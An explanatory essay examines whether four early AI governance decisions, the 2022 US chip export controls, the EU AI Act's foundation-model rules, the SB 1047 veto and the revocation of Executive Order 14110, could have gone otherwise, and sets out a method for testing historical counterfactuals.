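# Which early AI governance decisions could have gone otherwise? Chip export controls, SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the 2023 US executive order

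## The four decisions and what it means to call one contingent

Between October 2022 and January 2025, governments in the United States and the European Union made four decisions that shaped early law on artificial intelligence (AI). The US government cut China off from the most advanced AI chips. The EU agreed on rules for the most capable AI models. California's governor vetoed a safety bill known as SB 1047, and a new US president revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. Did these decisions depend on a few people or on a narrow contest, or would governments have made very similar ones anyway?

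The Bureau of Industry and Security, the office in the US Commerce Department that controls sensitive exports, issued the chip rule on 7 October 2022. From that month, sellers needed a government licence to export advanced AI chips, or much of the equipment for making them, to China. Congress did not have to vote, because the bureau used powers that Congress had granted it in 2018. According to the bureau's press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the public had 60 days to comment on rules that were already taking effect. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the licence requirement as a ban in practice, because officials told chip sellers to expect refusal. The restrictions also applied to foreign competitors through the foreign direct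 product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology.

On 8 December 2023, after three days of closed talks, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, reached a provisional deal on the AI Act. The Council's press release, *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), announced that developers of foundation models, the large multi-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, would have to meet transparency duties, and that a stricter regime would apply to "high impact" models. Parliament's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists assessing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents to the European Commission, the EU's executive, among the stricter duties. Parliament and the Council both still had to adopt the text, so no single office-holder had the power to decide.

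In California one man, Governor Gavin Newsom, did have that power, and he vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill would have required developers of large AI models to put in place safeguards against catastrophic harm and to be able to switch off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). It would also have set up a state Board of Frontier Models. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed that California should act before a catastrophe but objected to the bill's criteria for which models to cover.

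President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to report to the federal government on their training runs, security and safety tests. Revoking it also took one signature, which Donald Trump gave on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) cancelled it along with 77 other measures.

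### Why lawmakers count computation

All four decisions involve computation, or "compute". Developers train a modern AI model by having computers process enormous amounts of text or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its output. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, so the amount of computation gave lawmakers a rough guide to which models might be dangerous. Developers can also estimate it before training begins, whereas they can test for dangerous abilities only once a model exists. Very few companies sell AI chips. In 2022, CSIS cited an estimate that Nvidia, the American chip designer, made 95 percent of AI chip sales in China.

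The export rule restricted the supply of those chips. It applied only to chips that could both perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Chips with both properties suit the data centres where developers train large models. Fast chips for games consoles, which don't need such a connection, stayed on sale.

The EU AI Act, the Biden order and SB 1047 used compute thresholds, which are amounts of training computation above which a model's developer has legal duties. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were developing at the time. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set a temporary threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models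 trained mainly on biological sequence data, to apply until the Commerce Department defined its own conditions. The order also covered computing clusters with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second, which would need nearly twelve days at full theoretical speed to reach 10^26 operations. SB 1047 took into account the cost of training as well as the amount of computation.

The thresholds apply to foundation models. A developer trains a foundation model on broad data, largely by having it predict parts of the data without human labels, and the model can then be used for many different tasks. The Commission replaced the term with "general-purpose AI model" in a compromise text of 19 November 2023, as Kohn and van Neerven (2023) recount in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* The final law kept the new term with much the same meaning. Biden's order covered a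 narrower class, "dual-use" foundation models. These had at least tens of billions of parameters and showed, or could easily acquire, a high level of skill at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or evading human control.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends the compute count as the best tool then available for flagging potentially risky models, but concedes that it is not sufficient alone. Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 covered, or more so. This objection is strongest against a law in which the threshold determines who is covered at all, and weaker against the AI Act, because the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

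The harder problem is that the legal thresholds stay fixed while the computation that goes into leading models grows. It has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). If that pace has held, leading developers now use roughly fifty times as much as when the EU negotiators struck their deal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats the computation spent on a language model's initial training as a good example of a proxy that can go wrong. The AI Act directs the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, but the figure was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*).

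### What a veto and an executive order can do

A governor's veto stops one bill. The California legislature can override it with a two-thirds vote in each house, which means 27 votes in the Senate, according to the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024). It has 60 days to consider the veto, not counting joint recesses, under a rule that the California State Assembly (2024) reprinted in its daily file that October. A governor cannot use a veto to rewrite the policy in a bill like SB 1047 or to keep the legislature from sending a similar bill the next year. Newsom promised to keep working with the legislature on the subject in its next session, as Axios reported in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*.

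An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can use only powers that the Constitution or Congress has already granted. Biden, for instance, used the Defense Production Act, an older law about industry and national defence, to require reports on training runs. Issuing an order requires no vote, so the next president can cancel it without one.

Cancelling an order does not undo what officials have already done under it, though. The Biden administration said that agencies had met their goals under the order by the end of 2024, apart from a few deadlines that fell in 2025. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), which the law firm Wiley Rein published two days after the revocation, notes this and describes the fate of much of that work, such as the guidance on agencies' own use of AI, as uncertain. Trump ordered a review of everything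 done under the revoked orders, and then a second review, specific to AI, in the replacement order published in the Federal Register (2025) at the end of that month.

### Contingent and overdetermined

An outcome is contingent if a small, realistic change in circumstances would have altered it. An outcome is overdetermined if several separate causes would each have produced it, so removing one would have changed little.

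Suppose a family cancels a picnic because the father wakes up with a fever and nobody else can drive. If the weather is fine and the park is open, the cancellation is contingent on the fever, because they would have gone without it. Now suppose a thunderstorm is also coming and the park is closed for repairs. The family will still honestly give the fever as their reason for staying home, but the cancellation is overdetermined, because they would have stayed home even without the fever.

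The reasons people give for a decision, even when true, do not settle whether it was contingent. Newsom's veto message explains why he refused to sign SB 1047, but not whether other pressures would have stopped the bill if he had changed his mind. Settling that requires a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if some stated condition had been different.

The answer also depends on what one wants to explain. If the family has its picnic the following Sunday, the fever changed only the date. Similarly, someone can believe that the EU was bound to regulate foundation models in some form and still think the 10^25 threshold was an accident of the negotiations. The question of whether the AI Act was contingent is too loose to have one answer, so it has to be asked separately about the rules' existence, form, date and lasting effect.

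### A person or a contest

A decision can depend on something small in two ways. It can depend on an individual, when the person in the post did what a successor or stand-in would not have done, or on a contest, such as a vote, negotiation or election, that nearly went the other way.

A person's legal power to make a decision is a poor guide to whether the outcome depended on that person. Newsom alone could sign or veto SB 1047, but the veto depended on him, in the sense used here, only if another governor whom Californians might realistically have elected would have signed the same bill with the same companies lobbying. Decisions that look impersonal can also depend on individuals. The chip rule came from a large bureaucracy with a stated policy on China, yet a few officials may have given it a shape that their likely replacements would never have thought of.

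A contest can end differently with the same participants, as the EU AI Act talks could have. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed a code of conduct instead, while Parliament wanted stricter duties than the Commission's compromise offered. Nine days before the deal, Kohn and van Neerven wrote that continued disagreement might delay the Act considerably or even cause it to fail.

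The revocation of the 2023 executive order shows why it helps to separate whether an outcome was open from whether it depended on a particular person. By January 2025 the revocation surprised nobody; lawyers at Wiley Rein wrote that it had been "previewed for several months". If the outcome was ever open, that was before the presidential election of November 2024, which was competitive. But even if the election was very close, another Republican president might also have revoked the order.

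### Why the answer matters

Anyone who wants to influence decisions like these has to know what determines them. If the outcome depended on who held office, appointments matter, and so does the advice appointees receive. If it depended on a contest, timing and the few undecided votes matter. If it depended on neither, most of the effort to prevent the decision was wasted, and it would have been wiser to prepare for it.

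A decision deserves the most attention if it could have gone otherwise and was then hard to undo, because a modest effort at the right moment could have had effects for years. Decisions that were bound to happen or were soon reversed deserve less.

The legal form of a decision gives a first indication of how long it will last. Executive orders are the least durable. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order, and in June 2026 he signed one of his own, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It asks officials to design a voluntary framework through which AI developers could give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. Some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's order, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), although Biden's reporting duty was compulsory. An EU regulation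 is much harder to remove, since that takes a new law. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the threshold for the most capable models unchanged.

The chip rule is harder to reverse than its legal form suggests. The Commerce Department can withdraw or loosen an export rule about as quickly as it issued it, but it cannot undo what companies did in the meantime. When the first restrictions on Nvidia became public in September 2022, critics warned that Chinese chip designers would win the customers Nvidia lost and use the revenue to grow stronger. CSIS found that reasoning sound as far as it went, but thought the October limits on design software and chip-making equipment addressed the problem. If the critics turn out to be right, allowing Nvidia's sales again would not reverse the growth of its Chinese competitors.

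## How to test whether a decision could have gone otherwise

Nobody can rerun a decision with one condition changed, but nearly all claims about causes imply a counterfactual, as Levy (2015) points out in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*. Anyone who says that lobbying killed a bill is also claiming that the bill would probably have survived without the lobbying, so people who never write "what if" still rely on counterfactuals, but without rules. Levy also takes seriously the objections of the historian E. H. Carr, who dismissed counterfactual history as a parlour game. Carr complained that writers choose their turning points arbitrarily, speculate about what came next and arrive at the history they wanted.

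In 1996, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin published six widely used rules for judging counterfactuals. Virmajoki comments on all six in *Squeezing Water out of Stones* (2020). A counterfactual should state clearly what changes and what follows from it (clarity). Its assumptions should fit with one another and with the change (cotenability). It should alter as few established facts as possible (the minimal rewrite). The reasoning from the change to the result should agree with established theory and with established statistics. It should also have implications that researchers can check against other cases (projectability).

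A second body of advice comes from research on "critical junctures", periods in which people's choices can set an institution on a lasting course. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines a critical juncture as a relatively short period with a "substantially heightened probability" that such choices will affect the outcome in question. The period must be short compared with how long its effects last, and the probability must be higher than before and after the period.

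Scholars disagree about whether the definition of a critical juncture should include this openness. Collier and Munck report in *Tradition and Innovation in Critical Juncture Research* (2022) that many would rather establish case by case how much freedom people had to choose. That is safer for a test of contingency, because a definition that includes openness assumes the answer. Capoccia and Kelemen's advice on how to look for evidence is useful under either definition.

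The two sets of advice combine into a six-step procedure that applies equally to the chip controls, the SB 1047 veto, the EU's model rules and the revoked executive order. As an example, suppose a town council votes five to four to close the main street to cars, and one of the five was undecided until the afternoon of the vote.

### 1. Fix the level of outcome

The existence of the town's ban, its form (which vehicles it covers), its date (this spring) and its lasting result (whether the street is still closed three years later) are separate questions.

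Each of these levels suits a different purpose. Someone who wants to know whether any opposition could have succeeded should ask whether the ban could have been avoided altogether. The ban's form matters more if the details determine who bears the cost. Its date is worth explaining when people invest or move in response to a decision before anyone can reverse it. The lasting result is usually what people care about most, but it is also the hardest to trace because so many other events intervene.

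Levy shows how this choice can change the answer. Many historians have asked whether the First World War would have broken out if the assassin had failed to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914. "No war" could mean no war between Austria and Serbia or no world war, either that summer or over the next several years. A historian might reasonably answer yes to one version and no to another.

The institution under study also needs to be specified carefully. Capoccia and Kelemen note that a period can be critical for a country's party system but not for its type of government. Similarly, most laws may stay the same during a dramatic year in politics.

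Levy recommends describing the outcome in only moderate detail. Almost any outcome looks like an accident if one describes it precisely enough, because the probability of reaching it through several steps is the product of the probabilities of each step given the earlier ones. Five steps with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of only about 0.33.

### 2. Name an alternative that people considered and narrowly rejected

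The alternative should be something that could have happened at the time. For Capoccia and Kelemen, this can mean studying only options that were available to the decision-makers and that they considered and narrowly rejected. An account of a critical juncture must therefore include the options people rejected as well as the ones they chose, and the likely consequences of both. This is less speculative than it sounds, because officials often leave as many drafts, minutes and memos about a rejected option as about the one they chose.

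*Critical Junctures*, a later handbook chapter by Capoccia, breaks the work into four questions. Who were the key decision-makers? Which choices did they actually have? How close did they come to choosing differently? What would probably have followed if they had? Capoccia stresses that earlier conditions limit the options, even though people have real choices among them. In the town example, leaving the street open was a real option because four councillors voted for it, but building a tunnel under the street would not have been one if nobody had proposed it and the town couldn't have paid for it.

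A strict rule of this kind favours alternatives that left written records and excludes changes that nobody chose, such as a death in office or a different result in a close election. Those changes are often the best alternatives available, and researchers have used them to measure how much individual leaders matter. It makes sense to include them too, provided there is evidence from the time that they could easily have happened.

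Decisions that changed nothing, such as failed bills, deserve the same test as laws. If the council had rejected the ban by five to four, nothing on the street would have changed, but the vote would have been just as open. Capoccia and Kelemen call such cases near misses and count them as critical junctures. Someone who studies only the moments when institutions changed has selected cases by their result and can't tell what caused the change. Capoccia's research on Europe between the world wars avoided this problem by comparing democracies that collapsed with democracies that survived a similar crisis.

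### 3. Make the minimal rewrite

The next step is to imagine changing history just enough to bring about the alternative. Levy suggests judging whether a change is small by how probable it was beforehand. The plot against Franz Ferdinand was more likely to fail than to succeed, so a failed plot is a very small change. A victory for Al Gore in the 2000 US presidential election is another, since it would have taken only a few disputed ballots in Florida. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 is a poor candidate because whatever could have made the country democratic would have changed so much else that nobody could isolate the effect of democracy on the Cold War.

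Virmajoki disputes the rule, arguing that a far-fetched counterfactual can still explain something. If the outcome would have been different without some cause, then that cause mattered, however hard it is to imagine the world without it. That is right about causes in general, but Virmajoki also accepts that the rule fits when the aim is to show that events were contingent. For example, gravity is a cause of every plane crash, but that doesn't show that any crash nearly didn't happen.

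A counterfactual also has to specify how the change comes about. In Virmajoki's example, the oatmeal is missing from breakfast. If nobody went shopping, there is probably no bread either, but if the children ate the oatmeal, there is bread. Virmajoki recommends removing the oatmeal and leaving everything else in the kitchen alone, which works well for finding out what depends on the oatmeal. But a test of contingency also has to estimate how probable the change was, and nobody can do that for a change without a cause. For such a test, it is better to choose the most probable small change that would have led to the alternative and accept its side effects.

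In the town, the undecided councillor might have voted no because a shopkeeper called her an hour before the meeting. That call would have changed one vote and little else. She might also have voted no because the shopkeepers had run a much larger campaign, but that might have changed other votes too, and the campaign would still have been there the following month.

The cotenability criterion requires the assumptions behind a counterfactual to be compatible with the change it supposes. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the nineteenth-century American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly without railways. Jon Elster, whose critique Virmajoki discusses, objected to one possible support for this claim, that engineers would then have invented cars earlier, because a theory of invention that brings cars forward by fifty years should also produce the railways. Virmajoki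 thinks the criterion goes too far, since one can sensibly ask what would have happened next if a culture of 4,000 bacteria had contained 8,000, even though its growth rate rules that number out. This is a fair point when the change is simply stipulated, but in politics whatever caused the change usually persists. If a stronger campaign changed the councillor's vote, every later step has to take that campaign into account.

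### 4. Trace the next steps and ask who would have restored the result

Suppose the councillor votes no and the street stays open. The people who wanted it closed could still pursue the closure by other means. Levy asks anyone who builds a counterfactual to look for strategic behaviour that might return history to its original course. Here, the regional government could order the closure to reduce air pollution, or residents could collect signatures for a referendum and win it.

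Capoccia and Kelemen give a real example of such a substitute. In 1963 and 1964 the European Court of Justice ruled that individuals could rely on European law in national courts and that European law took precedence over national law. These rulings were fundamental to the European legal system, but Capoccia and Kelemen doubt that those two years were a critical juncture, because the court had a lasting interest in strengthening European law and a steady flow of cases. If it had not made the rulings then, it might well have made them later.

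They reach the opposite conclusion about Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, which allowed national courts to refer questions of European law to the European Court of Justice. A low-level German customs official suggested the provision during the negotiations. The governments didn't foresee its effects and might easily have left it out. If they had, nobody had both a strong motive to add it and a second opportunity to do so. Searching for substitutes therefore means asking who had lasting reasons to want the result and whether they would have had another chance to get it.

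General pressure for a decision is not enough to show that it would have happened anyway. Capoccia recounts the historical sociologist Thomas Ertman's study of the 1832 Reform Act, which changed how Britain elected its parliament. Demand for reform had existed since the middle of the eighteenth century, rising in hard times and falling in prosperous ones, but no reform followed until decisions by a few politicians made it possible. A claim that "someone would have done it anyway" should therefore name the person or institution and the power they would have used.

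Some political scientists prefer to explain outcomes by the conditions that existed before the juncture. One reason they give is that individual choices are hard to generalise about. That is a serious concern for anyone seeking a general theory, but it is not evidence that choices made little difference in a particular case.

The chain of events should be short, because the evidence usually supports only two or three moves by people with known interests. Tetlock and Belkin's criteria about theory and statistics help in assessing each move. If the restored closure depends on a referendum, for example, the useful statistics are how often residents elsewhere have forced one and how often they have won. Virmajoki is sceptical about testing social theories in this way, because a prediction may fail when some other assumption is wrong. That is a more serious problem for a grand theory of war than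 for a count of referendums.

Capoccia and Kelemen point out that what is counterfactual in one case may have happened in another, such as a similar town where the vote went the other way. They warn that if the second town voted later, its councillors may have learned from the first, in which case the two cases are not independent.

### 5. Estimate nearness and dependence separately, then multiply

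Nearness is the probability of the alternative condition, judged from before the event. Dependence is the probability that the outcome would have been different if that condition had held. Levy treats the plausibility of the change and the plausibility of its consequence as "two distinct questions", and the 2000 US election shows why. Al Gore came extremely close to winning, and many people believe he would not have invaded Iraq. The political scientist Frank Harvey concluded in a book on the question that a Gore administration would probably have gone to war too. His conclusion is disputed, but if it is correct, nearness was high and dependence was low.

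In the town, let the outcome be that the street is closed three years after the vote. If the council had voted no, the regional government would have ordered the closure with a chance of 0.4, and residents would have won a referendum with a chance of 0.5. The street stays open only if both routes fail. If the two are independent, that chance is

(1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

Dependence is therefore 0.3, even though one vote decided the matter that night. Dependence would be close to 1 for the narrower outcome that the street closed this spring, because neither route could have worked so quickly.

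Independence is a strong assumption. Worry about air pollution might drive both the regional order and the referendum, in which case they would tend to succeed or fail together and give less protection than two independent substitutes. At the extreme, the referendum succeeds whenever the regional order would have, and dependence rises from 0.3 to 0.5.

Suppose the councillor told a reporter the day before the vote that she was leaning towards yes but had serious doubts. A reasonable estimate of nearness, the probability that she would vote no, would be 0.2 to 0.4. Multiplying that by a dependence of 0.3 gives a probability of 0.06 to 0.12, as of the day before, that she would vote no and the street would still be open to cars three years later.

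The chances of the two routes are also uncertain. If the regional order has a chance of 0.3 to 0.5 and the referendum 0.4 to 0.6, dependence lies between 0.2 and 0.42, and the product between 0.04 and about 0.17. The top of this range is about four times the bottom, so a single figure such as 0.09 would be misleading.

The product also covers only this one alternative. A different councillor might have changed sides, so the total chance of another outcome could be higher. The two factors should be reported alongside the product, because different situations can give the same number. A nearness of 0.15 and a dependence of 0.8 give 0.12, and describe an improbable event that would have mattered a great deal. Swapping the two values also gives 0.12, but describes an open contest that mattered little.

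Judgments about how close an alternative came to happening are especially vulnerable to hindsight. People who know how something ended tend to think that ending was more likely beforehand than they would have without knowing it. Levy reports that working through alternative scenarios reduces this bias somewhat. Evidence from before the event also helps, such as vote counts, forecasts and what participants told others while still undecided.

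### 6. Check whether the result lasted

To weigh how long a result lasted together with how open it was, Capoccia and Kelemen propose a score for how critical a juncture was:

score = ((P1 − P0) / (1 − ln P1)) × ln(T1 / T0)

P0 is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P1 is its probability afterwards. The difference is the jump the juncture produced. Capoccia and Kelemen use the lowest point to account for near misses. If a ban looks likely to pass and then fails, the rules stay the same, so a simple before-and-after comparison would miss how close the ban came to passing.

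The divisor contains a natural logarithm, written ln, which is 0 for the number 1 and negative for numbers between 0 and 1. If the outcome is certain after the juncture, P1 and the divisor are both 1, so the jump counts in full. The divisor is larger when the outcome is less certain. For example, it is about 1.51 when P1 is 0.6.

T0 is the length of the juncture. Capoccia and Kelemen define T1 as the time from the end of the juncture to the outcome, but they also describe the ratio as comparing the duration of the impact with that of the juncture. The second reading is more useful for a decision that takes effect at once. They use it themselves when they compare January 1933, the month of political manoeuvres that made Hitler chancellor, with the twelve years of Nazi rule that followed. The logarithm keeps very old events from scoring highest merely because they are old. Each doubling of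 T1 adds about 0.69 to the time factor.

Capoccia and Kelemen contrast a decision that raises the probability of an outcome from 0.1 to 0.6 with one that raises it from 0.9 to 0.95. Without the time factor, the first scores 0.5 / 1.51, or about 0.33, and the second 0.05 / 1.05, or about 0.05. If both junctures lasted 3 months and their effects 36 months, the time factor is ln(36/3), or about 2.48. Multiplying by it gives scores of about 0.82 and 0.12. The table shows how the scores change with the duration of the effect.

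| Change in probability | 24 months | 36 months | 48 months | 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 1.28 |
| 0.9 to 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

In the original contrast the first decision comes years before the outcome and the second only hours before, which would widen the gap further.

Capoccia and Kelemen offer the formula as a heuristic and say they don't expect historians to calculate scores. The score has no natural unit, and a different way of weighting time would be just as defensible. The formula can also give odd results. If a nine-month dispute has an effect that lasts nine months, the time factor is ln 1 = 0, so the score is 0 no matter how much the probabilities changed.

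The four AI decisions have had only roughly two to four years to take effect, so T1 is still small and may grow. A low score today might mean only that the decision is recent. It is more informative to ask what has happened to each result since, who has tried to reverse it and what reversing it would now take.

### Three ways to get it wrong

The easiest mistake is to change too much. If we imagine the town with a council full of cyclists, the street closes every time, but we learn nothing about the actual vote. A writer makes the same mistake by replacing a politician with an ideal opponent of the policy instead of the person who would probably have held the post.

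A subtler mistake is to change the level of outcome partway through an argument. One person may say that the closure depended on one vote, which is true of this spring. Another may object that the region would have closed the street anyway, but that claim is about the next three years. Both claims can be true, so neither refutes the other.

It is also a mistake to assume that anyone with the legal power to decide had a free choice. Suppose the ban needs the mayor's signature. She may legally refuse, but if the council can overrule her within a week and her party would expel her, we learn little from her signature about whether the ban could have been avoided. The opposite mistake is to assume that powerful interests left her no choice. Capoccia and Kelemen treat this as a question for evidence and cite the historian Henry Ashby Turner, who asked whether hidden interests had steered the men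 who brought Hitler to power in January 1933. Turner concluded from documents, many of them previously unavailable, that these men had been free to follow their own inclinations and that a military regime had been a real alternative.

### Can anyone check such estimates?

Critics can object that the probabilities in step 5 are subjective and that the arithmetic makes guesses look like measurements. *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses* (Tetlock, 1998) offers some evidence for this. It found that experts on world politics tended to reject claims that history had nearly gone differently when those claims threatened their preferred explanations of the past, especially if the experts scored high on a need for closure and simplicity. Analysts may therefore find high dependence everywhere or none at all, according to whether they prefer to explain events by great individuals or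 by economic forces.

In *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021) quantified policy counterfactuals. They interviewed 15 experts, grouped American views of China into four schools and estimated the probability each school would give to five possible futures. Then they altered the past in four ways and estimated the probabilities again. For instance, they estimated that if the United States had pressed Taiwan more consistently to prepare its defences, the school most worried about China would have lowered its forecast of Chinese military aggression within ten years only from 39 to 32 percent. Altering several events that the experts had treated as turning points barely changed the forecasts.

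The exercise was a pilot, and the three researchers inferred the experts' probabilities from what they had said and written. It measures what analysts would believe about an altered past, which may differ from what would have happened. Scoblic and colleagues reject the charge that such numbers are meaningless. They reply that the best participants in forecasting tournaments gave well-calibrated probabilities for real events, meaning that things they rated at 70 percent happened about 70 percent of the time. They also cite research on simulated worlds, where researchers can rerun history. Both findings are encouraging, but neither proves that anyone can estimate the chance of a different vote in a real council.

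A better and more modest defence of using a number is that a phrase such as "it could easily have gone the other way" is just as subjective and much harder to contradict. If people give their estimate as a range, explain their reasons and label it as their own, a critic can say which part is wrong. Critics may even be able to test parts of it against new evidence, although *Predicting The Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2026) observes that few historians have considered making explicit predictions and testing them. In the town example, someone might produce a poll from the week of the vote in which residents strongly favoured the ban, and argue that a referendum would have had a 0.8 chance of succeeding instead of 0.5. Dependence would then fall from 0.3 to 0.12, and the undecided councillor would have mattered less than she seemed to.

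## What evidence can show that a person or a narrow vote mattered

The poll changed the estimate for the town because it was evidence about one number, the chance that a referendum would succeed. Most evidence about real decisions is similarly narrow, so an estimate needs several kinds. A vote count, for example, may help in judging nearness but show almost nothing about dependence, and the reverse may be true of a successor's behaviour.

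### Drafts and inside accounts

Drafts and earlier proposals show which options existed and when each was first raised. If a clause first appears in one official's draft, is missing from every rival text and survives colleagues' objections, its form probably depended on that official. It probably didn't if three agencies had already proposed much the same clause. Drafts are weaker evidence of how seriously anyone took an option, because officials sometimes write up alternatives that their superiors have already ruled out.

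Drafts also help correct the habit of crediting a decision to whoever signed it. On the legal blog Notice & Comment, political scientist Sharece Thrower praises Andrew Rudalevige's book *By Executive Order* for drawing attention to the role of bureaucrats in presidential orders. If staff shaped an order, a different president might have changed it less than one would assume from the signature, and a different senior official might have changed it more.

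Participants can explain things that no document records, such as who wavered and why, but they also have reasons to exaggerate their own part. An official may want a legacy, and a lobbyist has clients who pay for results. Harvard's *How much do leaders matter?* cites a study in which chief executives attributed 30 percent of their firm's performance to themselves, and other researchers' estimate that chief executives explain 14 percent of a company's profitability. Performance and profitability are different measures, so the gap only suggests that chief executives exaggerate. Company directors gave chief executives even more credit, 40 percent, so vanity can't fully explain the higher figures.

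The best check is testimony that goes against the witness's own interests. An opponent who admits that a certain official made the difference is more credible than the official's former staff. It also helps to compare later accounts with what the same people wrote while the matter was still undecided. Later accounts can understate a person's influence as well as exaggerate it, because someone who made an unpopular decision may claim to have had no choice.

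### Vote counts

Legislators often know roughly how a vote will end before it takes place, and they can adjust their own votes accordingly. Suppose a bill needs 51 of 100 votes and its sponsor has 60 promises. She can let nine members from districts that oppose the bill vote no, and it will pass 51 to 49 even though it was never in danger of failing.

A lopsided vote can hide a close decision in the same way. A bill might be two votes short until its sponsor drops a clause in the final week, then pass 90 to 10 because few members want to be on the losing side. Someone who saw only the final count would not know that two holdouts had shaped the law and nearly blocked it.

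Some votes are not about policy. Gray and Jenkins (2022) point out in *Messaging, policy and "credible" votes* that many recorded votes in the US Congress are purely symbolic or procedural, or concern bills with no chance of becoming law. A legislator may also support a bill because she expects someone else to stop it. The margin by which a vetoed bill such as SB 1047 first passed is therefore weak evidence of how many members would have voted to override the veto.

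The closeness of a vote depends on how many people would have had to switch sides to change the result, after allowing for any extra votes the winners could have called on. That number should come from the count at the last moment when the outcome was still open. Party leaders' private tallies, committee votes and votes on amendments can all help establish that count.

### Forecasts made before the event

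Hindsight distorts judgments of how close a decision was, but it cannot affect a forecast dated before the decision. It also cannot affect how companies behaved beforehand, and a firm that hires lawyers to comply with a bill presumably thinks the bill might pass. A good check is to write the strongest case for the alternative outcome using only documents from before the decision, and to estimate that outcome's probability before reading later accounts.

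A decision can be easy to forecast and still depend entirely on who makes it. Suppose every reporter in a state capital puts the chance of a veto at 95 percent because the governor has promised one. A different governor might still have signed the bill. The relevant forecast for that alternative is the one for the election or appointment that put the governor in office.

### Other governments and successors

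If several governments with different people in office make the same decision, it probably resulted from shared pressures rather than particular people. This inference fails if one government copied another or gave in to its demands, which is a particular concern when allies adopt similar export controls. Researchers can check for this by looking for signs that the government that acted later was already moving in that direction on its own.

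Similar cases can also show how often the losing side tends to try again. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, studied local referendums on land conservation. Municipalities where a referendum barely failed later held about one extra referendum for every two narrow defeats.

Successors provide the most direct comparison because they hold the same office. When a successor reverses a decision at once, that is good evidence that the two would have chosen differently. A decision that survives is harder to interpret. Because executive orders are so easy to change, as Thrower notes in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), a president who leaves one in place probably doesn't object to it strongly, but might never have issued it. *Persistent unilateral action* argues that an order can strengthen the interest groups that favour a policy and soften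 the opposition, so the successor may face different politics than the first president did. The successor's statements about the policy before it existed are therefore better evidence than a later decision to keep it.

### Leaders who died in office

None of this evidence shows how often individuals matter in general. To find out, economists have looked for large groups of cases in which the person in charge changed by chance. Ordinary changes of leader are unsuitable because a weak economy can itself make a leader lose the next election.

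Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents between 1945 and 2000. For the 57 deaths with suitable data, they compared average economic growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after it, excluding the year of the death. In Mozambique, for example, the economy shrank by an average of 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 percent a year after he died.

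One such case could be a coincidence, so Jones and Olken tested whether growth changed more around these deaths than it normally does. Their statistic, J, is the variance of the observed changes divided by the variance that ordinary fluctuations would produce. It should be about 1 if leaders make no difference, and it came to 1.312. If the quality of one leader is unrelated to that of the next, the size of the effect is

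θ = σ × √((J − 1) / T).

Here σ, the standard deviation of yearly growth, is about 0.06, and T, the number of years on each side of the death, is five. This gives a θ of about 0.015, so a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year.

Jones and Olken found a larger effect in autocracies, about 2.1 points, and detected none in democracies. The effect was strongest where no party or legislature restrained the autocrat. Inflation also changed after autocrats died, but the evidence on taxes, spending and trade policy was ambiguous.

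*Hit or Miss?* (2009) compares assassination attempts that killed a national leader with attempts that failed, using cases from 1875 to 2004. Once an attack is under way, luck largely determines whether the leader survives. Countries were about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after a failed attempt. Killing democratic leaders had no comparable effect on institutions. A failed attempt can also have effects, such as a crackdown, so the gap may not be entirely due to the leader's death.

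The more recent *Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler, 2021) used a different method and arrived at nearly the same figure for growth. Berry and Fowler kept each leader's term intact but shuffled the order of the terms within each country 1,000 times. If leaders matter, the growth figures should fit the real order better than the shuffled ones, and they did in all but three of the shuffles. Berry and Fowler estimate that differences between leaders explain about 24 percent of the variation in growth within countries.

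They found little evidence of such an effect in countries that had always been democracies. One explanation they offer is that democracies choose leaders of more even quality, so replacing one changes little even if leadership matters. But Easterly and Pennings (2020) report in *Leader Value Added* that leaders' contributions to growth vary at least as much in democracies as in autocracies.

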